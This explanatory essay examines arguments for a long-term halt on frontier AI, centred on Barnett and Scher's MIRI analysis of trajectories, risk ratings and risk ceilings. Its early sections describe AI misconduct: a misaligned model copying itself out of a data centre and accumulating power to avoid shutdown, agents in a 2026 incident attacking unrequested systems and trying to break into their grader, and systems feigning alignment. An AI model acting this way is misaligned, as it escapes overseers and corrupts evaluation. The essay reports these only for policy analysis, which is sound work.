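# Why some analyses of AI's future conclude that only a long-term halt avoids unacceptable risk

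## The proposal to halt frontier AI and the harms it is meant to prevent

A long-term halt on frontier AI would be a worldwide, enforced stop to work on the most capable AI systems until researchers could show that continuing was safe. Nobody knows how long that would take, but supporters talk of decades. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher make the fullest case for a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Both work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They compare the main courses that AI development could take and find an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the halt. Many people who share their fears want a more limited measure. The terms for the various proposals overlap, so two people can both call for a "pause" and disagree about most of what it involves.

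Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, or those close to them, and the work of building stronger ones. A chess program that outplays every human does not count, because it can only play chess. Developers train frontier systems by using specialised chips to process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. "Compute" refers both to the chips and to the amount of calculation they do. Developers do not write the system's behaviour line by line, so they have to find out after training how it behaves. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned.

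Most of these proposals aim to prevent or postpone superintelligence. Barnett and Scher define it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. This is a high bar because it compares the AI with humanity as a whole. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as a human at the vast majority of intellectual tasks, such as one that could replace any remote worker. Other people set a lower threshold for superintelligence, and the difference matters a good deal when somebody tries to ban it.

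No AI system in late 2026 is superintelligent in MIRI's sense, but frontier models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models that could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier now do most of the coding at the leading AI companies. In comments on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, signatories describe models making new discoveries in mathematics and finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Models also do a growing share of AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei dated a drastic speed-up to about the summer of 2026 and attributed it mainly to AI's increasing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that feedback loop ran fast enough, it would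 produce what the field calls an intelligence explosion.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

Barnett and Scher judge each possible course of AI development by how likely it is to end in one of four catastrophes.

Loss of control worries MIRI most. In this scenario, AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of goals that people do not share, and human extinction is the likely result. For example, a misaligned model might copy itself out of its developer's data centre, get hold of computing power elsewhere, and gather money and influence until nobody could shut it down. The term refers to humanity's control over its own future, so it does not cover a company briefly losing control of one model. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They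 also tried to break into the program that was grading their work. No one was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei thinks that a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage, even if its aims were no worse. The incident involved misaligned behaviour but fell well short of loss of control as MIRI defines it.

Misuse occurs when a malicious or careless person uses AI to do enormous harm. This can happen without misalignment, because the system may simply be doing what that person asks. In the standard example, someone with no laboratory experience gets enough help from a model to make a dangerous virus. Barnett and Scher count accidents as well as attacks as misuse.

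The third catastrophe is war between great powers over AI. The United States might try to build superintelligence in the hope of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could effectively resist it. If China expected the United States to gain that lead within a year or two, it might threaten war unless the project stopped. Fighting could start before the system existed, whether or not it would have worked as planned.

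Lock-in means that bad values or a bad political order become permanent. For example, a government could build a superintelligence that obeys it, then use it to shut down every rival project and force other countries to submit. There might be no one left who could remove the resulting global dictatorship. Successful alignment would therefore prevent loss of control but could still lead to lock-in if the wrong people gave the orders.

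The four harms overlap. For instance, thieves who steal a powerful model can misuse it, and the theft also increases the number of groups able to do frontier work, which makes a later halt harder to arrange and so raises the risk of losing control. The harms also differ in severity. Barnett and Scher include catastrophes short of extinction, such as a war that most of humanity survives. Mass unemployment and floods of propaganda, which feature in much of the public debate about AI, are not among the four.

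### Stopping, slowing and being able to stop

Barnett and Scher define the halt as a collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment, lasting as long as safety requires. Deployment means putting a finished model to use, so the halt could apply to existing systems as well as those in training. It could end only once researchers have robust solutions to the technical problems that make powerful AI dangerous. Barnett and Scher admit that the field does not yet know what all of those problems are. They expect AI development to resume one day, perhaps through a single international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

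A limited pause lasts for months or a few years, and development is usually expected to resume afterward. It can stand alone or be a step toward a halt. In MIRI's account, the world might first deal with an emergency, such as an escaped AI, then pause for months or years and use that time to build the institutions for a moratorium lasting years or decades. The pause could begin in one country if it were far enough ahead of the rest.

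Pacing means using rules to slow frontier development without stopping it. Amodei, who has done the most to spread the term, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". So he offers pacing as an alternative to a halt and would not accept it as the first stage of one.

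An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, such as records of where the advanced chips are and a body with the authority to order a data centre to stop. Building one does not commit anyone to using it. Barnett and Scher see too little political will for a halt at present, so they mainly ask for the switch. They think people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want it too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also asked for the means to slow down, without specifying a speed or a date. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

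A halt on frontier AI would still allow much other AI. In its *Summary* of the paper, a plain-language version from 2026, MIRI expects many AI activities to stay legal, and gives the example of narrow AI, built for one sort of task, for biological and medical problems. Programs that look for tumours in scans would presumably still be allowed, as would research to improve them. It is harder to say what would happen to the general-purpose assistants and coding agents that people use now. That depends on which activities count as dangerous, a question Barnett and Scher leave for further research. They want to restrict as little computing as safety allows, but they warn that dangerous and harmless work can run on the same chips and may be difficult to tell apart.

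### From a six-month pause to a ban

The first demand to get wide attention was for a limited pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments impose it if the companies would not. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

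The letter's proposed pause applied to training above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 itself could stay in use, and the signatories said they were not asking for "a pause on AI development in general". The call for "at least" six months left room for a longer pause. The letter said future systems should be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but it did not make meeting that standard a condition for restarting training, so the proposal was a limited pause rather than a halt. The same six months could have begun a halt if governments had agreed to keep training suspended afterwards until researchers had shown it to be safe.

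The laboratories did not pause. Later in 2023, many AI scientists and company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who favored quite different ones could sign it.

The Future of Life Institute released the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute's press release, which Hardin (2026) reissued as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mixture of signatories,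 including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 134,000 people have now signed the statement, compared with about 32,000 for the 2023 letter.

Its supporters described it differently. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023 and called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed, said in the same press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are partly right. Like a halt, the prohibition would begin at once, have no end date, and could be lifted by evidence of safety, though the public would also have to agree. But it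 covers only superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and it leaves open what companies may do with frontier systems that fall short of that.

In 2026 calls for restraint began to come from inside the industry. Employees issued their statement in July, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. Other major developers backed the essay, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Some wanted more than a slower pace. On 23 September the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

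*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI development in the United States that would last until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models. The pause has no fixed length, but it is limited because it would end once the regulator is ready, even if researchers have not solved alignment.

The ban is harder to classify. Unlike MIRI's halt, it is permanent, but in principle it leaves all other AI work legal once the pause is over. How much it would stop depends on how superintelligence is defined. If the term means a system that surpasses humanity at everything of strategic importance, companies could keep strengthening their models below that point, and the ban would be compatible with pacing. Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold. Their definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human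 performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, which is closer to what MIRI calls AGI. A strict regulator might decide that frontier companies had already reached that threshold, and the ban would then work much like a halt inside the United States. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), uses only "exceeds", which would leave out systems that only match human performance. Abroad, the bill would make it US policy to keep anyone else from building superintelligence, by seeking agreements with other countries, working with allies and using tools such as export controls.

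Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors were still pressing for it on 1 December. That day, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that AI safety experts thought Amodei's proposed legislation would let dangerous progress continue.

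## How the argument rules out every course but one

Barnett and Scher reach their conclusion by elimination. They rate four broad courses, which they call trajectories or scenarios, for each of the four catastrophes. Such an argument depends on listing the right options as well as rating them correctly. Even then, the one course left may be one that nobody can bring about.

### Four trajectories and their ratings

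In Off Switch and Halt, governments build the ability to shut down dangerous AI projects and eventually use it. They might reach a halt indirectly, if a frightening accident persuades them to act, or if a country racing to build superintelligence decides that its own project is too dangerous and tries to stop everyone's. For Barnett and Scher, the advantages are careful development, international legitimacy and slower disruption of society. The drawbacks are that a halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is an incomplete strategy, since somebody must still work out how to resume development.

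In the US National Project, the American government increasingly controls domestic AI development, keeps chips and technical secrets from rivals, and races to build superintelligence, probably by using AI systems as automated researchers. It could then use its decisive strategic advantage to stop competing projects abroad. The scenario comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and from an essay that Amodei wrote in 2024, two years before he called for pacing. A central project could enforce safeguards and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it would also feed an arms race and break international norms.

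Under Light-Touch, companies' chief executives and boards make the main decisions and governments intervene little, though they might demand better security or discourage companies from racing each other. This was roughly the situation when the paper came out in May 2025, and MIRI still described the world that way in April 2026. The economic benefits would come fast and other countries would feel less provoked. Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement can last, because they find it hard to imagine governments standing back once private companies have systems that can help design new weapons.

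In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, the great powers keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to attack any project that goes too far. An attack might start with hacking and end with destroying data centres. This resembles the deterrence scheme that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors call mutual assured AI malfunction. AI would develop more slowly, and countries would need to cooperate only a little. But nobody knows how stable the arrangement would be, and a single attack could escalate.

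Barnett and Scher rate the four trajectories as follows.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are their own judgement, and they say most of the ratings follow from the general description of each scenario. They attach no probabilities to Low, Mid and High, so a High for war may mean a different probability than a High for loss of control, and it certainly means a different amount of harm.

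Even so, for anyone who accepts the table's entries, the halt is the best course whichever catastrophe they fear most, because it does at least as well as every other trajectory in every column. But this doesn't show that the other three are unacceptable. To reject them, Barnett and Scher need a cut-off for how much risk is acceptable.

### Where the cut-off falls

The paper never gives a rule for rejecting trajectories, but its verdict fits a simple one, which is to reject any trajectory with a High rating. The US National Project has three Highs, Light-Touch has two, Threat of Sabotage has one and the halt has none.

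By this rule, Threat of Sabotage fails only because of its war rating. If that rating were Mid, it would pass too, and the halt would no longer be the only course left. The rating is also among the least certain in the table. Barnett and Scher acknowledge considerable uncertainty about whether such a regime would arise, what it would look like and how stable it would be. They also suggest ways to make it more stable, such as letting rivals monitor each other's projects, or dismantling some data centres so that a secret attempt to build stronger AI would take longer.

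The halt has a lock-in rating of Mid. A reader who thought a dictatorship could easily capture a worldwide monitoring system might raise that to High, which would make the halt unacceptable, like the other three courses.

Barnett and Scher also object to Threat of Sabotage for a reason that does not depend on war. Even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek a decisive advantage, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. In effect, this objection treats a Mid rating for loss of control as too high. A rule that required a Low rating for loss of control would also leave only the halt, and it would suit anyone who considers extinction far worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives.

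The choice between these rules affects how much the argument depends on misaligned AI. Under the rule against High ratings, removing the whole loss-of-control column would not change the result. The US National Project would still fail on war and lock-in, Light-Touch on misuse, and Threat of Sabotage on war. The argument might therefore seem to hold even for people who expect alignment to be easy.

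The argument rules out every course but one only if the trajectories stay exactly as described. A government could tackle misuse directly by restricting the open release of powerful models and making companies guard them against theft. If that lowered the misuse rating for Light-Touch to Mid, its only remaining High rating would be for loss of control. Most realistic improvements to the current course likewise address some of the other dangers, which leaves the argument more dependent on misalignment.

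### Courses without a row

Barnett and Scher call their scenarios illustrative and expect the actual future to be a mix of them. They think their analysis also applies to slightly modified versions, but several courses people propose differ from the scenarios by more than a slight modification.

One example is Chips for Peace, a proposal that the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe published in 2024. In Barnett and Scher's version, the United States and China would let each other monitor their AI projects and then raise their systems' capabilities slowly, each checking that the other was not building a superintelligence or seeking a decisive advantage. They treat this as one way Light-Touch might end, although it would require far more government involvement than the name suggests. It would presumably carry less risk of war than ordinary Light-Touch, and perhaps less misuse, but they do not rate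 it separately in the table.

An agreement to allow slow, monitored development would have to forbid misaligned AI while letting capabilities grow. Some advocates of a long-term halt consider this impossible at present because researchers cannot reliably tell an aligned system from a misaligned one. Their objection is serious if alignment is hard. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, slow and monitored development might do better than any of the three trajectories they reject.

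Defensive acceleration is another ending of Light-Touch. Its advocates, among them Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, want to build protective technology faster than attackers can build weapons. For this to work if powerful AI spreads widely, defences would have to hold in every important field, because the threat of retaliation does not deter a suicidal terrorist. Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons in particular to stay easier to make than to stop. They concede that the odds could improve if governments became much more involved and the supply of dangerous materials and equipment were strictly controlled.

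The most important gaps concern slower development. The paper includes a limited pause only as a stage on the way to a long moratorium, and it does not mention pacing by that name. Limited pauses and pacing are now the main alternatives to a halt among people who take the danger seriously, and rejecting the other three rows does not rule them out.

The line between accepted and rejected courses is also blurred for Threat of Sabotage. Barnett and Scher say that with enough mutual monitoring and enough chips taken out of use, it would come to resemble a global off switch. Countries would watch each other's AI work closely and be able to stop it. The main remaining difference would be whether they had agreed to this or been frightened into it.

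### The seven premises

A complete case for the halt therefore needs a claim about pacing and pauses as well as claims about the halt itself. It can be set out in seven premises. Their numbering and wording are a reconstruction, since Barnett and Scher do not present their argument this way.

1. On its present course, AI development carries more risk of catastrophe than people should accept.
2. If developers build superintelligence soon, loss of control is the likely result.
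3. The danger would come too fast for people to correct their mistakes along the way.
4. Racing, deterrence and light regulation add risks of misuse, war or lock-in.
5. Neither pacing nor a limited pause lowers the risk enough.
6. Countries can agree on a long halt and enforce it.
7. The harms of a halt are smaller than the harms it prevents.

Premises 1 to 5 count against the alternatives to a halt. They could all be true even if a halt were impossible, in which case every available course would be unacceptable. The argument gives a reason to try for a halt only when the last two premises are added.

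Barnett and Scher devote most of their argument to the dangers of racing, deterrence and light regulation. For the US National Project alone, they list seven kinds of failure, including China taking the lead and an authoritarian takeover at home. They offer much less support for the other premises, and some of that support is outside the paper.

They acknowledge that they do not argue thoroughly that loss of control is likely, and they refer readers to earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Barnett and Jeremy Gillen. Their own brief argument is that researchers know very little about what goals an AI system picks up in training and cannot reliably inspect those goals, and that an advanced system could convincingly pretend to be aligned. The case for the risk that most worries MIRI therefore depends on evidence from elsewhere.

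They argue for only part of the premise about speed. Developers need time to notice and solve problems, they say, so a project in a race would deal only with the easiest ones. But they assume the rate at which AI will improve, expecting it to go from about human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and possibly much faster. The premise requires a transition much faster than the slow end of that range, because nine years would leave a good deal of time to correct mistakes, while nine weeks would leave almost none.

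They call the risk unacceptable but don't set a standard for acceptable risk. One of the questions they leave for future research is whether monitoring of AI chips should aim to prevent only extinction, or also disasters that would kill millions or billions of people. The answer would affect how strict the rules had to be.

Barnett and Scher argue that a pause of a year or two would probably end too soon, because making AI safe may take decades. They also argue that a pause in the United States alone would fail once other countries caught up. This second point is hard to dispute, but it applies only to national pauses. The estimate of decades is much less certain, and Barnett and Scher say it is unclear exactly how hard alignment is.

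The paper assumes that a halt is feasible, despite the lack of political will for one when it was written. Many of its roughly 400 research questions concern how to set up, monitor and enforce a halt, and MIRI has since drafted a treaty for that purpose.

They give more attention to the risk that a halt could lead to dictatorship than to the harm of delay. To reduce that risk, they want a treaty that binds many countries equally. MIRI later rated the risk of lock-in as relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and higher if a halt comes after the United States has won a decisive advantage. The paper lists slower benefits as a drawback but doesn't estimate what people would lose, for example through delayed medical treatments.

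### The assumptions behind the premises

In an appendix, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute, under twelve headings. Several match the argument's premises: that a halt is politically and technically feasible, that alignment is hard, that dangerous AI will arrive within years or decades, and that other strategies carry major risks that are difficult to reduce. Barnett and Scher also assume that AI could match and exceed people in every intellectual field, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

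Other assumptions are that the United States and China will both recognize the importance of AI, that the United States might try to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it could, and that China might threaten war if it found out. Another is that such an advantage is achievable, but only with advanced AI. If it were impossible and everybody knew it, China would have less to fear from an American project, and the ratings for the risk of war should be lower. If governments wrongly believed it was possible, that belief could still lead to war.

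They also assume that defence will often fail against AI-assisted attacks, especially biological ones. If defence could keep pace, the misuse rating for Light-Touch would look too high. Finally, they assume that their four scenarios will somewhat resemble what happens.

The last assumption is that nobody wins a race to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think it would be about as bad for the United States to get there first as for China, because the system would probably be misaligned and kill everyone, whoever built it. This follows from their view that alignment is hard. A reader who thinks alignment is easy should reject this assumption, and should also doubt that loss of control is likely and that safety research needs decades. Many of the assumptions that the appendix lists separately would therefore prove right or wrong together.

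### Attempting a halt and achieving one

The Low ratings in the top row of the table apply to a successful halt. Barnett and Scher expect such a halt to give humanity many years to understand AI, and they rate the trajectory as though it had done so. They mention the difficulty of achieving a halt only as a drawback, and it doesn't affect the ratings.

They treat the US National Project differently. If it succeeded, it would produce a superintelligence that did what its makers intended, and the risk of losing control would be low. They rate that risk High because they consider what could go wrong along the way. A fair comparison would also consider attempts at a halt that fail.

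If talks on a halt broke down early, little would be lost but time. A treaty that held back careful developers while a careless one worked in secret would be much worse. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) warn in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* that if a moratorium slows AI without stopping it, and slows the most advanced and cautious developers most, those developers may lose the lead they need to build defences in time. A failed moratorium, they write, "may be much worse than not attempting it at all".

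Whether attempting a halt is safer than the best alternative depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a halt succeeds, 60% if the attempt fails, and 40% on the best alternative course. If the attempt has a chance *p* of success, the overall risk of trying, in per cent, is 5*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 55*p*. That is below 40% only if *p* is greater than 20/55, so the attempt must have more than about a 36% chance of success to be the safer choice.

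In general, the chance of success must exceed the added risk of failing rather than taking the best alternative, divided by the added risk of failing rather than succeeding. The next table, also using invented numbers, shows how this threshold changes.

| Risk if the halt succeeds | Risk if the attempt fails | Risk on the best alternative | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 40% | 36% |
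| 5% | 45% | 40% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 20% | 73% |
| 5% | 85% | 80% | 6% |

The bottom row is closest to MIRI's position. People who expect catastrophe on every other course have little to lose from a failed attempt at a halt, so even a slim chance of success justifies trying. For someone who thinks the best alternative carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the same attempt could be a bad gamble. Much of the disagreement over whether a halt is realistic may come from disagreement about how dangerous the alternatives are, because the more dangerous they are, the smaller the chance of success needed to justify an attempt.

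The lower-risk course may still be unacceptably risky. With the original numbers and an even chance that the attempt succeeds, the overall risk is 32.5%, which is better than 40% but still enormous. If society would accept no more than a 10% risk, the attempt would need a better than 90% chance of success. People can choose to attempt a halt but cannot guarantee that it will succeed, so even if only a halt avoids unacceptable risk, they could have no acceptable option.

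The calculation treats the attempt as a single bet, which makes it look riskier than it has to be. A government that saw early that talks were failing could return to its next-best course and avoid much of the damage. This is a good reason to build the off switch first, as Barnett and Scher recommend, because countries could set up monitoring before anyone had to stop work. Preparing would still carry some danger, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a government could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends.

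### An earlier comparison with a less settled verdict

Barnett and Scher say the analysis by Martin, Bullock and Katzke is one of the two earlier works most similar to theirs. It came out five months before theirs and compares three strategies. Its Strategic Advantage closely resembles their US National Project, and its Global Moratorium resembles their halt, though it covers slowing as well as stopping AI above a certain level of capability. None of the three strategies is equivalent to their Threat of Sabotage.

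The remaining strategy, Cooperative Development, fills much of the gap in the later table. Governments would regulate AI at home and through international agreements, keep trustworthy developers ahead, and use those developers' aligned systems to protect society before dangerous systems spread. Martin and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, so the strategy aims to make the best use of the time before then.

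They examine how the best strategy changes with two unknowns. The first is the time until transformative AI, which they define as AI that could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They call anything under 5 years short and anything over 20 years long. The second is the difficulty of alignment, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are good enough. At 4 to 7, researchers would need techniques that are still experimental, such as tools for reading a model's internal workings. At 8 to 10, alignment would require fundamentally new approaches or be impossible.

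If more than 20 years remain, Martin and colleagues favor Cooperative Development however hard alignment is, because researchers would have time to make progress without a moratorium. If less time remains and alignment is very hard, they favor a moratorium, because developing AI becomes what they call a "suicide race", in which it makes no difference who finishes first. If time is short and alignment is easy, they lean towards Strategic Advantage, since misuse and hostile rivals become the larger worry. The choice is least clear when alignment is moderately hard. They would then consider a national project or a moratorium if time were short, and stronger cooperation if there were 5 to 20 years.

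Extremely short timelines are an exception. If transformative AI were only two or three years away, they think a moratorium could be worthwhile even if alignment were fairly easy, because society would have little time to prepare for misuse and conflict.

MIRI's conclusion matches one corner of this map, where alignment is very hard and time is not long. Barnett and Scher are firmly on the hard side. They estimate that years to decades remain, and the long end of that range falls in the region where Martin and colleagues would prefer cooperation. Events since then have made the long end less plausible. If AI progress did speed up drastically in 2026, as Amodei reports, time is probably short, and the choice depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

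Martin and colleagues also leave feasibility out of their main comparison, though they say so openly. They assume that all three strategies are possible in principle and that the reader starts roughly indifferent between them, which they call unrealistic. When they consider how likely campaigners would be to get each strategy adopted, they rank Cooperative Development first and the moratorium last. Their reasons include the lack of progress in legislatures and the differences between AI and the technologies that countries have managed to restrict, such as biological weapons and human cloning.

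They do not regard this ranking as final. A moratorium could build on existing export controls for chips, and the other strategies face severe difficulties. Cooperative Development has to maintain safety standards among competing companies during rapid change, while Strategic Advantage has to avoid both war and dictatorship. They also consider how easily a government could switch strategies later. Cooperative Development leaves the other two strategies open. An arms race is hard to leave once begun, and a moratorium may be hard to lift safely if chips have kept improving.

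Nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be, so a government has to choose a strategy that will still work tolerably well if its estimate is wrong. Underestimating the difficulty could lead to extinction, while overestimating it could mean losing years of benefits or, if the moratorium failed, the chance to build defences. Someone who thinks alignment is probably manageable might therefore still prefer a moratorium, provided it had a good chance of holding.

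## What makes a risk unacceptable

The first premise is that AI development on its present course carries more risk of catastrophe than people should accept. It combines an estimate of the risk with a standard for how much risk is acceptable, so two people who both put the chance of human extinction at 5% can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

Some people reject any risk above a fixed probability, whatever the benefits. Others weigh expected benefits against expected harms, so they would accept even a large risk if the potential benefit were large enough. Still others ask who bears the risk and whether those people agreed to it. In their view, a company may not risk strangers' lives without consent, even if the strangers would probably benefit.

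Barnett and Scher do not state their standard for unacceptable risk. Rejecting every trajectory with a High rating would amount to a ceiling on risk, but without a number, it cannot be used to decide whether 5% is too much. Even people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have to choose a standard. They cannot assume that any sensible standard would forbid building it, because under some published models a 50% or even 90% risk of extinction would be acceptable.

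### How monthly risks add up

A ceiling also needs a period of time, because a risk that seems tolerable for a month may be intolerable over ten years. Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 1%, the chance of getting through one month is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Over many months the chance of survival comes very close to e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

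*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The total hazard *H* is then 0.12, and the probability *P* is about 11%. The two numbers are nearly equal for small risks, but the gap widens as *H* grows because *P* cannot exceed 100%.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It imagines outside assessors who estimate the risk from each company. In its example, if nobody slows AI down, it goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work in 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Regulation could reduce this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies,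 40% averages out to roughly 1% per company per month, which the government could use as a cap.

The group chose these numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Other estimates are much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. The 75% figure is for takeover, which might not kill everyone.

A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Three companies that each add 0.01 a month together add 0.03, so they reach 0.51 after 17 months, close to the 1.5 years in the example. If regulation lengthens the period, the same cap allows a higher cumulative hazard.

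| Time that three companies spend at the cap | Cumulative hazard | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.36 | 30% |
| 17 months | 0.51 | 40% |
| 2.5 years | 0.90 | 59% |
| 5 years | 1.80 | 83% |

The AI Futures Project does not suggest staying at the cap for five years. It thinks rules in the United States alone could gain at most a year or so. But a monthly cap does not limit the total risk, which would reach 83% if all three companies stayed at the cap for five years. To keep the total below 10% over that period, each company would have to stay under about 0.06% a month, a seventeenth of the proposed cap.

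The total risk stays limited over a long period only if the hazard keeps falling. Suppose the three companies started at the cap and safety research halved their hazard every year. The cumulative hazard would never pass 0.52, so the total risk would level off at about 40%. If the hazard stayed constant, takeover would eventually become almost certain.

Gan also separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each step forward. A monthly cap on risk may therefore fail to reduce the total. If all the danger came from the steps and totaled 75%, three companies could meet the cap by spreading the same steps over 46 months, and the total would still be 75%. If the danger came from operating models, going slower would raise the total. In both cases, the extra time helps only if researchers use it to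 make the models safer.

An average can also hide changes in risk over time. In Gan's reconstruction of the example, the combined hazard for all companies starts below 0.5% a month, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. A company could stay well under the cap for a year and then exceed it many times over within weeks.

### The comparison with aviation

The AI Futures Project's threshold is a 1% chance per month, for one company, of an accident that could disempower or kill all of humanity. The project itself calls this threshold "enormously high". It cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is roughly 1 in 73,000 per hour, about 14,000 times the aviation limit.

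The comparison with aviation is unfair in some respects. Airliners make so many flights that a tiny risk on each one adds up. If the world's airliners flew 100 million hours a year, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would occur about once a decade. Engineers could then investigate it and change the design. Although frontier AI has only a few developers, which might seem to justify a looser limit per hour, nobody could investigate an extinction afterward, which is a reason for a stricter one.

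The two numbers also have different purposes. The aviation limit is meant to keep flying safe. The AI Futures Project set its cap by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk on its own if other countries, such as China, did not regulate adequately. So 40% is an estimate of what one government could achieve, and the group does not argue that people should be content with it. The group also warns that companies might find even 1% a month extremely difficult to meet.

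Whoever enforces a ceiling must also decide what counts as crossing it, because a takeover would probably happen in many steps. An early sign might be that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, and a late sign might be that more than a billion people are dead. The AI Futures Project prefers early thresholds because governments may be unable to intervene by the time a late one is reached, but it admits that early thresholds are vague and harder to agree on.

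### What experts think of thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The experts firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and also opposed leaving the job to governments alone (−0.42). They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds (1.56) and agreed that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54).

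The survey's respondents opposed having a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). Most wanted several kinds of threshold, with different limits for different harms. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Respondents reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold, though cost-benefit analysis had more support as a basis than the public's preferences did. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

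These results don't support any particular ceiling, whether 1% a month or one in a billion. They also predate the rapid progress of 2026, and the survey may have encouraged people to favor thresholds by asking so much about them. But they do show that the field had not agreed on a number, so Barnett and Scher did not overlook one when they left the standard unstated.

### Growth against extinction

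Economists often weigh risks to life against money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones does this for the risk of extinction. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a constant yearly chance that everyone dies, and society chooses how long to keep using AI.

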